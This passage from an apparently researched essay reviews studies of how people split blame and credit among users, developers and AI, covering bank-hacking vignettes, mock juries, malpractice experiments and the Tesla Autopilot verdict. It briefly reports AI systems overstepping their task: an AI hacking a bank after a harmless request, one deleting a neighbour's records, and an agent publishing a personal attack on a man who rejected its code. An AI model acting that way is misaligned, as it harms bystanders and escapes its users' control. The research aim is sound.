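The other two versions come closer to isolating autonomy, since Henry does nothing criminal in either. Henry's blame hardly changed between them, even though the AI is much more independent in the one where it also chooses the goal. The groups were small, so the true difference could be as large as about 13 points in either direction. Even so, if blame shifted steadily from user to AI as autonomy grew, the shift should have been visible here, especially as Henry also contributes less. Either Henry's wrongdoing explains most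 of the earlier drop, or the only kind of autonomy that matters is choosing the harmful act, which the AI did in both versions.

### The same act by a human and an AI

Study 3 swapped the roles of the human and the AI. Some of its 160 participants read that a "rogue" AI orders Henry to hack the bank and he does. The rest read that the AI tells him to "generate money quickly" and hacking is his own idea. Studies 2 and 3 together provide blame ratings for a human and an AI in each role.

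| Role | Blame when a human has it | Blame when an AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks because of an order | 87 | 47 |
| Makes a harmless request | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack after a harmless request | 94 | 74 |

Henry, the human, got 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI in every role. The AI's blame for hacking was 26 points higher when hacking was its own idea than when it was following an order, which is fairly good evidence that autonomy affects how much people blame the AI. Henry's blame was 7 points higher, but his ratings were already too high to rise much further. Following an order seems to excuse an AI but not a person.

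There is much weaker evidence that autonomy affects how much participants blame the user. Participants blamed the instructor less for a harmless request than for an order to hack, by 37 points when a human instructed an AI and by 31 points when an AI instructed a human. Henry, the human in the second case, could have refused the AI's order, so he was never a mere tool, yet the instructor's blame still fell by nearly as much. The content of the instruction may therefore explain most of the drop. The comparison is rough because the instructor was an AI in one case and Carro and Lagnado recruited the two samples separately. Participants in Study 3 were about seven years older on average.

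Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, also found that conduct matters most. Their three studies, with 628 people, described humans and machines acting independently of each other in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. Carro and Lagnado's participants, by contrast, judged the human clearly more harshly. This may be because hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, and people may doubt that an AI can intend a crime the way a person does.

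### Adding the developer

Study 4 added the company that built the AI. In the version where Henry orders the hacking, the company had learned in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version with the harmless request, the company had done too little testing to find the problem.

Participants gave the developer 78 points of blame for ignoring the test results and 82 for inadequate testing. Surprisingly, they blamed the developer no more for knowingly releasing a dangerous product, but in that version a malicious user was also at fault. When Henry's request was harmless, the developer got more blame than the AI (68) or Henry (36).

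Participants gave Henry, the user who ordered the crime, 88 points of blame, about the same as in Study 2, even though the developer had been reckless. They also thought the losses were much more likely to have happened without him, rating that likelihood at 59 compared with about 23. They apparently blamed him for what he tried to do, whether or not the losses depended on his order.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that, for the harmless request, the developer's presence reduced the causal role people assigned to the user but not the role they assigned to the AI. The table compares the studies that used this request.

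| Study | What the story adds | Henry's causal role | AI's causal role | Henry's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 42.2 | 80.4 | 45.0 | 78.4 |
| 2 | Henry wants money for a campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| 4 | The developer tested too little, and Henry left the AI unsupervised | 38.1 | 73.3 | 36.4 | 68.5 |
| 5 | The AI has two components | 25.0 | 68.7 (model), 78.4 (tool) | 28.2 | 69.9 (model), 79.3 (tool) |

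Their conclusion comes from comparing Study 4 with Study 2. Henry's causal rating fell by 13 points (p = 0.040), while the AI's fell by 6, which was not significant. But the fact that only one drop was significant does not show that the two drops differ, and the direct test found no significant difference between them.

Study 2 also mentions Henry's political campaign, which gives him a motive, while Study 4 leaves it out. Study 1 leaves it out too, so it is arguably the better baseline. Henry's causal rating was only 4 points lower in Study 4 than in Study 1, and the AI's was 7 points lower. The data don't establish that blaming a developer protects the user more than it protects the AI.

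In Study 4, Henry also goes grocery shopping while the AI works, although the developer expects users to watch it. His absence should have increased the blame he received, so it may have hidden part of any reduction caused by the developer.

### Splitting the AI into parts

Most AI agents combine a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, with software that carries them out. Study 5 described the two as separate components, and participants rated each one.

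After a harmless request, Henry got 28 points of blame, compared with 45 in Study 1. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (its interval runs from about 5 to 29 points), though the samples were again recruited separately. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the AI's components and leave less for the user. A simpler possibility is that the longer description made it more obvious how much the AI had done without Henry. When he ordered the hacking, he got 93 points of blame, and splitting the AI into components did not reduce this.

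The tool that carried out the transfers got 9 points more blame than the language model that had directed it to hack the accounts (p = 0.039), even though the model had chosen the means. Blame therefore seems to depend on closeness to the harm as well as on which part chose the means, at least between two parts of the same machine.

The paper also reports that splitting the AI lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone. The tool was rated 78.4, almost the same as the undivided AI.

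### Changing the machine but not the human

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, kept the humans' conduct the same, which avoided the main problem with the bank story. In their first study, 145 people read about workplace and other accidents involving either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one accident, the robot or machine is moving a metal rod along a production line when the rod impales a worker's shoulder. Participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine on a seven-point scale. They blamed the manager responsible for safety about equally in both cases, with a difference of 0.03 points and an interval from −0.08 to 0.15.

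In the third study, 282 people read about an armed military robot that fires during a raid and kills a girl. Some read that the robot had advanced sensors and needed little human oversight, while others read about a less capable robot. The table gives average blame on the same seven-point scale.

| Who is blamed | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
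| The commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| The operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

When the robot was more sophisticated, participants blamed it more but did not reliably blame either human less. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that autonomy moves blame from people to machines.

The result may not apply to every kind of delegation, because autonomy may reduce a user's blame only when it makes the harm harder to foresee. The officer and the operator knowingly sent an armed robot into a raid, so they could foresee that somebody might be shot, however intelligent the robot was. Henry had much less reason to expect a bank robbery.

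### Supervision and approval

Users of AI agents can often choose to approve each action, step in only when something looks wrong, or let the agent run. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments that compared these arrangements. In the first, 260 people read about a hospital patient who dies after an AI system called Astra wrongly gives them low priority. Depending on the version, a nurse had to authorise Astra's decisions, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running.

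Participants held Astra equally responsible whether the nurse authorised decisions, only monitored them or had no control over them. Their ratings of the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it were very similar in the first two cases. All three ratings changed a lot when the nurse had no control. The nurse's rating changed most, by more than 1.39 standard deviations, presumably because people thought a nurse who could not step in was less responsible.

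*Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (2024) reports that, in similar cases involving vehicles and soldiers, participants shifted blame to manufacturers and technology executives as the human user became less involved or when the user did not know about the programming that led to the harm. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed amount of blame among them. Autonomy seems to reduce the user's blame in these experiments, but much of that blame shifts to other people.

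The second hospital experiment, with 520 participants, also varied how well the system was designed. The system counted as well designed if it responded to the considerations that the people involved would think morally decisive, and if at least one person understood its abilities and limits. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the design was poor, but poor design made no significant difference to how responsible they held the nurse, who was nearest to the patient.

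#### Approving work that the AI did

Formal approval may matter less than how much of the work the human did before approving. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 people judged a human reviewer after a legal recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. The reviewer was responsible for the recommendation in all three versions of the scenario, but the AI's part in preparing it varied.

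| The AI's part | Reviewer's responsibility (1–7) | AI's responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds and organises documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Writes a recommendation that the reviewer can check and change | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Does most of the analysis, while the reviewer looks for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer was never malicious, so deliberate wrongdoing cannot explain the 1.69-point drop. The reviewer's responsibility kept falling between the second and third versions, whereas Henry's blame did not. This suggests that a user may get less blame even for an output they approved if the AI did most of the thinking.

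But Liu and Li stress that they changed the AI's abilities, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once. The reviewer who only looked for procedural errors had less chance to notice the problem, and people may have responded to that instead of to the AI's autonomy. The ratings also combine blame with legal responsibility and the duty to prevent mistakes. The participants were aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city, and every version included the AI.

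#### Having a choice

An approval step may be little more than a formality. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions for each emergency, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

Participants who only ever had one action to choose from felt less responsible for the crash, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of actions did not significantly affect how responsible they thought the developer was. Participants with one action could reject it but rarely did. Faas and colleagues argue that the option to reject it was not a meaningful choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone.

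Observers may be less forgiving. Across several experiments, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake when the human could in theory have taken control. This happened even when the human had no time or ability to do so, as in some self-driving car crashes. An overseer with a single button to press could therefore feel hardly responsible and still get much of the blame. (How this affects the way overseers work is a separate question.)

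Users often approve an agent's individual steps without seeing what they will lead to. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* gives the example of a record of 47 approvals that contains nothing about the eventual outcome. None of the experiments above tests whether observers treat approval of every step as approval of the result. If they do, asking users for permission more often would increase their blame without making the harm easier to foresee.

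### A test that separates autonomy from wrongdoing

To find out whether autonomy itself reduces a user's blame, researchers need to vary the user's aim and the AI's freedom independently. Awad and colleagues did something similar for cars by varying the human's mistake and the machine's mistake separately. A version of the bank story could look like this:

| | The AI follows exact steps | The AI chooses the steps |
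|---|---|---|
| **The user means no harm** | Henry lists accounts to transfer money from, wrongly believing they are his | Henry asks for money, and the AI decides to hack a bank |
| **The user means harm** | Henry tells the AI which accounts to hack and how | Henry tells the AI to steal money in any way it can |

If the AI's autonomy reduces the user's blame, Henry should get less blame in the right-hand column in both rows. If only his wrongdoing matters, his blame should depend only on the row. Carro and Lagnado compared the bottom left version with the top right one, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

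The researchers would also have to state how easily Henry could have foreseen the harm, and vary that separately if possible. Assuming a standard deviation of about 30 points, they would need roughly 140 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between any two versions. Carro and Lagnado had between 50 and about 80 per version.

### What this means for claim (b)

When a user orders harm, the results fit fairly well with the prediction that AI use leaves blame unchanged. Participants gave Henry 87 points of blame for ordering the AI to hack the bank and 94 for choosing to hack it himself. These scores come from two separate samples, but the difference of about 7 points suggests that using an AI reduces a deliberate wrongdoer's blame only a little, if at all.

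The prediction is harder to apply when the user makes a harmless request and the AI chooses harmful means. A person working alone cannot rob a bank by making a vague request, so there is no obvious comparison without AI. The closest is a human assistant who receives the same request and commits the same crime. If Henry also got about 50 points of blame for what the assistant did, his lower blame would come from delegating the task, not from using AI.

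The direct tests of claim (b) involved people who published a text or were sitting in a car. If Robin had instead asked an agent to attract more readers, and the agent had published disinformation without showing it to anyone first, Robin might well have received less blame than for writing the same post by hand. That would contradict claim (b), but no experiment described here makes this comparison.

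Undark (2026) describes a similar real case, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a man named Shambaugh after he rejected its contribution to a software project. The person responsible for the agent later told him anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. Observers could take this as an excuse, because the operator did not choose the attack, or as an admission of neglect. The second reading becomes more plausible as such cases become widely known, because a user who has heard of them can no longer say the harm was unforeseeable.

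## Jury studies and liability rules

A jury in an American civil case can cost someone money by assigning blame, unlike the participants who blamed Henry or Hank. Jurors often divide the fault among the parties in percentages, which the judge uses to work out who owes what. An AI system cannot be a party, because it is not a legal person and has nothing to pay with. A juror who thinks the machine was partly at fault must therefore assign its share to someone else.

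Most disputes end before trial, but juries influence those too. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) notes that the likely jury verdict is an important consideration in settlement negotiations.

### Fault that an AI cannot bear

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), is an experiment on who bears the share of responsibility that people assign to an AI. The mock jurors were 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four invented cases in which somebody lost $100,000 by accident after another person used an AI system called GenAIZ. In one case, a restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website and gives it the password to a server he shares with a neighbour. GenAIZ deletes the neighbour's business records to free up space. The neighbour is the victim, the restaurant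 owner is the user, and the company that built GenAIZ is also its deployer.

The researchers first taught participants a simplified version of the negligence test, based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.
2. The researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and they divided it again among the other three.
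3. They learned how the law converts fault into payments and divided it once more, while a calculator on the screen displayed the amounts.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants gave it some fault in 97 of the 389 usable answers, mostly where it had done visible damage. About 37% of participants gave it some fault for deleting the records, compared with 10% for supplying a safe diet plan with a warning to see a doctor.

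Some of these jurors treated the AI as an independent actor. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and did not want to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35% but added that it could delete only what the deployer allowed it to, so that 35% was arguably the company's fault.

### Two measures of blame leakage

Nguyen and colleagues use the term blame leakage for fault that moves from the AI to the user or victim rather than to the deployer. They illustrate it with three jurors who judged a case about a leaked novel. An author emails his manuscript to a friend, who uploads it to GenAIZ for feedback. The company trains the AI on the file, other users extract long passages, and the author loses his book deal. All three jurors began with the same percentages.

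| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, phase 1 | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, phase 2 | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, phase 2 | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, phase 2 | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, a division the paper calls the absolute reference. Compared with that reference, Juror B shifted 8 points from the deployer to others, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. Juror C shifted 25 points, more than the AI's whole share, because they also took away 10 of the deployer's own points.

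The proportional reference treats the AI as if it had never been on the list. It removes the AI's share, *a*, and multiplies every other share by 100/(100 − *a*) so that they add up to 100 again. Here the multiplier is 100/85, which gives 11.8 for the victim, 47.1 for the deployer and 41.2 for the user. Juror B's answer is the same after rounding, so by this measure Juror B leaked nothing. Juror C still gave the victim 13.2 points more than this reference and the user 3.8 points more.

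| | Absolute reference | Proportional reference |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that could be measured | 97 | 95 |
| Leakage to the user only | 31 | 13 |
| Leakage to the victim only | 23 | 10 |
| Leakage to both | 17 | 3 |
| Any leakage | 71 (73%) | 26 (27%) |

(Two answers had given the AI all of the fault, which leaves nothing to scale up. The researchers also ignored very small deviations.)

The 73% includes everyone who, like Juror B, never changed their view of how the three human parties compared. That figure is evidence of a mistake only if the deployer should be held responsible for everything the AI does. Nguyen and colleagues present arguments for that position but don't commit to it. The 27% counts people who became harsher on the user or the victim, relative to the other parties, once they could no longer blame the AI.

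The paper justifies the proportional measure by citing courts that scale up the remaining shares when one of several wrongdoers is bankrupt. The comparison is imperfect because a bankrupt driver, for example, is usually a stranger to the other defendants, whereas the deployer built GenAIZ and put it into service. A juror who had blamed the AI because the company failed to restrain it should arguably have followed Juror A. One participant in another case explicitly took that approach, writing that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

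By the absolute measure, the victim gained fault in 40 answers, almost as many as the user's 48. Madeleine Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, would lead us to expect leakage mainly to the user. The victim may have gained this much because every victim in the stories could have prevented the loss. The neighbour, for example, had ignored two emails recommending backups. A bystander might be blamed much less.

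The experiment also lacks a group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Some people change their answers when asked again, so the AI's removal may not have caused all of the leakage.

### What a few percentage points cost

The amount a victim loses to leakage depends on the state. Under comparative negligence, the victim's share of the fault reduces the compensation, so a victim who is 10% at fault can recover $90,000 of a $100,000 loss. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

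Other rules determine how much each defendant pays. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all of the compensation from any defendant who is at least partly at fault, though some states allow this only against a defendant with most of the fault.

The table applies these rules to the three jurors' answers. It assumes comparative negligence, a deployer who can pay and a user who has no money.

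| Victim / deployer / user | Proportionate liability | Joint and several above a 51% threshold | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A: 10 / 55 / 35 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Juror B: 12 / 47 / 41 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Juror C: 25 / 30 / 45 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Juror B's rescaling costs the victim $43,000 under the 51% threshold. Under full joint and several liability it costs only $2,000, because the fault shifted to the user doesn't affect how much the victim can collect. Under contributory negligence, the victim would get nothing under any of the three jurors' fault allocations.

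Jurors who know about these thresholds might adjust the facts to get the result they want, but few participants did so in the third phase. Among those who had learned about a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only about rules without one. Across all four rules, knowing about the threshold made an outcome that favoured the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely (interval 0.3 to 7.6), but the effect was not significant for any single rule.

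The few who crossed the threshold did not mention money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, and repeated the earlier reasoning almost word for word. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had promised to keep the data safe, although the story contained no such promise.

These participants decided without lawyers or other jurors to persuade them, and the researchers did not tell them who could afford to pay. For contributory negligence, only 23% of the answers were close enough to the threshold to be likely to cross it, so the experiment was a weak test of that rule.

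### Doctors who follow or override an AI

All the GenAIZ cases involve an AI, so they don't show how using one changes a person's liability. Experiments on medical malpractice come closer to showing this. The answer matters to doctors because, according to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they may be liable for following an AI's wrong advice or for rejecting its correct advice. The review also mentions that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may be a factor.

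In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked a representative sample of about 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. In each scenario, an AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment always harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability.

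In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 German doctors, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinion often decides the case. The table sorts the results by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
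|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint.)

In a 2020 study, participants rated a doctor's decision 1.22 points more reasonable when it matched the AI's recommendation, whichever dose the doctor chose. They rated it 0.68 points more reasonable when the doctor gave the standard dose, whether or not the AI had recommended it. As a result, a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice seemed less reasonable than one who gave a huge dose because the AI recommended it. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, since malpractice law traditionally protects standard care.

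The American results from 2023 have the same pattern, and Tacconelli and colleagues describe them as a replication. But the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The two nonstandard-advice versions no longer differed significantly, so a doctor who received nonstandard advice was about equally safe following or overriding it. Attitudes to AI may have changed in the three years between the studies, or the difference may come from the samples and the questionnaires.

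In every version, German doctors rated their fictional colleague more favourably than the public did. They were most critical of a doctor who gave the large dose when the AI had recommended the standard one, but the sample of 248 doctors was too small to measure such differences precisely.

Hindsight makes all of these results harder to interpret. The patient always came to harm, so a doctor who overrode the AI had rejected advice that turned out to be better. Participants may have punished the doctor for that mistake and not for disagreeing with a machine. They might have reacted the same way if the doctor had ignored a senior colleague.

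Tobia and colleagues also excluded 693 people for failing comprehension checks, and the number of participants per version ranged from 284 to 401. The findings held when they included everyone. Neither experiment had a doctor who received no AI advice, and Tobia and colleagues warn that their study cannot show whether hospitals would be safer without such systems.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI finds

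A study led by Michael Bernstein did include a version without AI. In it, more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a patient's brain (Garris, *Fault Lines*, 2025). The figures below are for the brain bleed.

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
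| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often it misses abnormalities | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

This tests the blame half of claim (b). With at most about 270 people per version, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance, but the increase of nearly 19 points when the AI found the bleed is too large for that. Using an AI thus left the radiologist's liability roughly unchanged when the AI made the same mistake, and increased it when the AI was right.

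Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and that information about its errors corrects this belief. The belief could explain why jurors are hard on a radiologist who contradicts the AI. It explains the drop from 50% to 33% less naturally, because there the radiologist and the AI agreed. If participants learned that the AI rarely misses anything, they may have thought that relying on it was reasonable, or that a bleed the AI missed must have been hard to see.

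Jurors can blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed that an AI found, even if they don't overestimate the AI. The AI's finding shows that the bleed was detectable and gives the radiologist a reason to look again. In the Path Model, this increases the radiologist's capacity to prevent the harm. An experiment comparing warnings from an AI with warnings from a human colleague would show whether the source matters.

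Blame also depended on how the radiologist used the AI. In a follow-up described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who misses a bleed that the AI has flagged. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the patient then receives a drug that worsens the bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed to meet the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the AI's result in hand, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

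The difference of about 22 points has an interval from roughly 11 to 33. The second radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion but had formed an independent opinion and put more effort into it. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier study, so double reading may remove most of the extra liability, though it takes more of the radiologist's time. This comparison is approximate because the two percentages come from different samples.

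### Benavides v. Tesla

Real juries have decided few cases about AI. One of the best known arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

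In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, McGee, and one-third to Tesla, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. McGee's share was somewhat larger than the 56% to 59% that Awad and colleagues found for a human who shared an error with an automated car, but his conduct was worse than that of Hank, the driver in their study.

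Autopilot was not a party to the case. The jurors may have thought of Tesla's share as blame for the software, for the company's decisions or for both, and we cannot tell which from the verdict.

The plaintiffs focused on Tesla's decisions, arguing that the company should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) also lists the name "Autopilot" among the complaints, because it may lead drivers to overestimate the system.

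Tesla maintains that McGee alone was at fault. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that the missing features were not customary in 2019, and that nobody needs a warning against driving without looking at the road.

#### From one-third of the fault to most of the money

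Autobody News' *Tesla Ordered to Pay Part of $329M Award in Autopilot Verdict* reported a total award of $329 million. About $129 million was compensation, and Tesla owed 33% of that, or roughly $42.6 million. Tesla also owed all of the other $200 million, which was punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. CBT News puts Tesla's total at $243 million, so Tesla has to pay almost three-quarters of the award although it had one-third of the fault.

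Percentages of fault can be a poor guide to how severely jurors judge a party. Mock jurors who only divide 100 points of fault between a driver and a company cannot indicate that the company also deserves punishment.

The award also depended on who sued. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so they had no fault of their own to deduct. If McGee had sued Tesla for his own injuries and the jury had divided the fault the same way, he would have collected nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School.

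The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber filed its brief there in July 2026. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems and restricted punitive damages, but Electrek reports that it died in committee in March.

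### Rules that override lay blame

Legislators and courts can decide who pays for an AI's share of the fault instead of leaving it to jurors' intuitions. One model is vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two, and because the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, the victim could collect all the damages from the employer.

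If courts treated an AI as the deployer's employee, the AI's 15 points in the novel case would go to the deployer automatically, as they did with Juror A. To apply this rule, a court would have to let jurors give the AI a percentage of the fault, as in the first phase of the experiment, and then add it to the deployer's. If jurors aren't allowed to assign fault to the AI, they spread those 15 points among the other parties, and nobody can identify them afterwards.

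Applying vicarious liability to AI would also require deciding who counts as the AI's employer. GenAIZ belonged to the company that built it, but when a firm buys an AI agent to do its bookkeeping, the firm looks more like the employer than the developer does. Vicarious liability could then increase what the firm owes.

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. No American state has adopted such a rule specifically for AI, according to Nguyen and colleagues. They report that the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. When two or more companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them.

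Such a rule makes it less important whether people blame the company for an AI's mistake. Lay judgments still matter where a court must decide whether the product was as safe as people may expect. In Florida, for example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce explains that one test of a defect is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. People who think AI is nearly perfect might call a system defective for errors that an engineer would consider unavoidable.

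Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower change for the United States, under which two or more parties who carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a single harm would be jointly and severally liable. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The victim could then collect from a solvent deployer even if jurors had shifted the AI's blame to a user who can't pay.

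The proposal would not have helped in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim, because the victim's own share is still deducted from the compensation. It could also hurt users who have money. For example, a hospital with 5% of the fault might have to pay a bankrupt AI company's 95%. The authors acknowledge that the cost could slow small AI companies, but think the incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

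Colorado has chosen to divide the fault instead. A law passed in May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers discrimination claims about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it allocates fault between the system's developer and deployer based on how much each was at fault. In a case like the biased lending that Nyilasy and colleagues described, fault would be divided between the AI company and the bank. The bank employee, to whom participants gave more than half of the responsibility, is neither a developer nor a deployer.

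## Real incidents and disputes over credit

News reports and court rulings show whom managers, judges and companies credited or punished for work done with AI. They do not show what would have happened to the same person without the AI, so no single case can test claim (b). The press also rarely covers ordinary cases, such as a manager praising an employee for good work done with a chatbot or a lawyer catching an invented citation before filing. Published cases are therefore poor evidence of how often people lose credit or take blame. They are more useful for studying the motives and rules that the vignettes left out.

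### Workers whose managers credited the AI

The Next Web, drawing on a Business Insider report by Shubham Agarwal, tells the story of Aubrey, who spent over a year speeding up an expensive medical manufacturing process. Her manager asked her to present the result to senior leaders as the work of the chatbot Claude. She compromised by praising Claude while making clear that she had done the hard part. The manager interrupted and told the room that she had built it all in a minute with AI. Weeks later she got a lukewarm annual review, and her boss admitted that the moment had counted against her.

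In most of the experiments on credit, participants knew that someone had used AI and drew their own conclusions, but Aubrey's audience heard a false account from her manager, who may have wanted to show the leadership how much the team was getting out of AI. It is also unclear why she didn't get the better review. Her boss may have believed that Claude did the work, which would be a credit discount, or may have disliked hearing her contradict the manager.

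Deepak, the developer whose promotion stalled, had begun naming the coding agents he used to be transparent about his work, and his managers then credited the agents with everything he did well. "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility," he says. This resembles the credit–blame asymmetry, but he is describing a duty to check the output, and the article mentions no mistake for which anyone blamed him.

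Both stories come from the workers, and their managers might explain the review and the promotion differently. Still, the stories fit Christoph Riedl's view that managers who learn only that someone used AI assume the AI led the work. Some software makes that assumption easier, such as Claude Code, which adds a co-author line to code it helped write but doesn't mark which lines it wrote. OpenHands, a coding platform cofounded by the computer scientist Graham Neubig, footnotes the lines an AI wrote. A team at IBM has built a toolkit for recording what a chatbot generated and what a person checked. Such records could correct an honest manager's assumption, but Aubrey's manager had already heard her account and talked over it.

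### Credit for the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's own account of the division of labour. Alpöge writes that he chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler "toy" problem, and that he found a setting where they might work again. From there, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe". For example, the proof applies a chain of theta lifts, operations that convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that, for a sum over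 numbers up to X, the length of the chain should be the square root of X. Alpöge counts tens of such moments.

So Claude supplied some of the central ideas as well as carrying out a plan. If people give credit mainly for ideas, Alpöge should have lost a good deal of it.

Alpöge seems to have lost little credit among mathematicians. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the two organisations behind Lean and its main library congratulated him on "Alpöge's proof". Rubinstein (2026), a number theorist who ran his own computer checks, put both names in the title of *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) writes that Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's assistance, and also that AI has now overtaken humans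 in perhaps the hardest of mental pursuits. These statements conflict only if credit is a fixed total. Yates can admire the AI's ability without taking anything away from Alpöge's achievement, whereas study participants could not do so when a scale forced them to divide the authorship.

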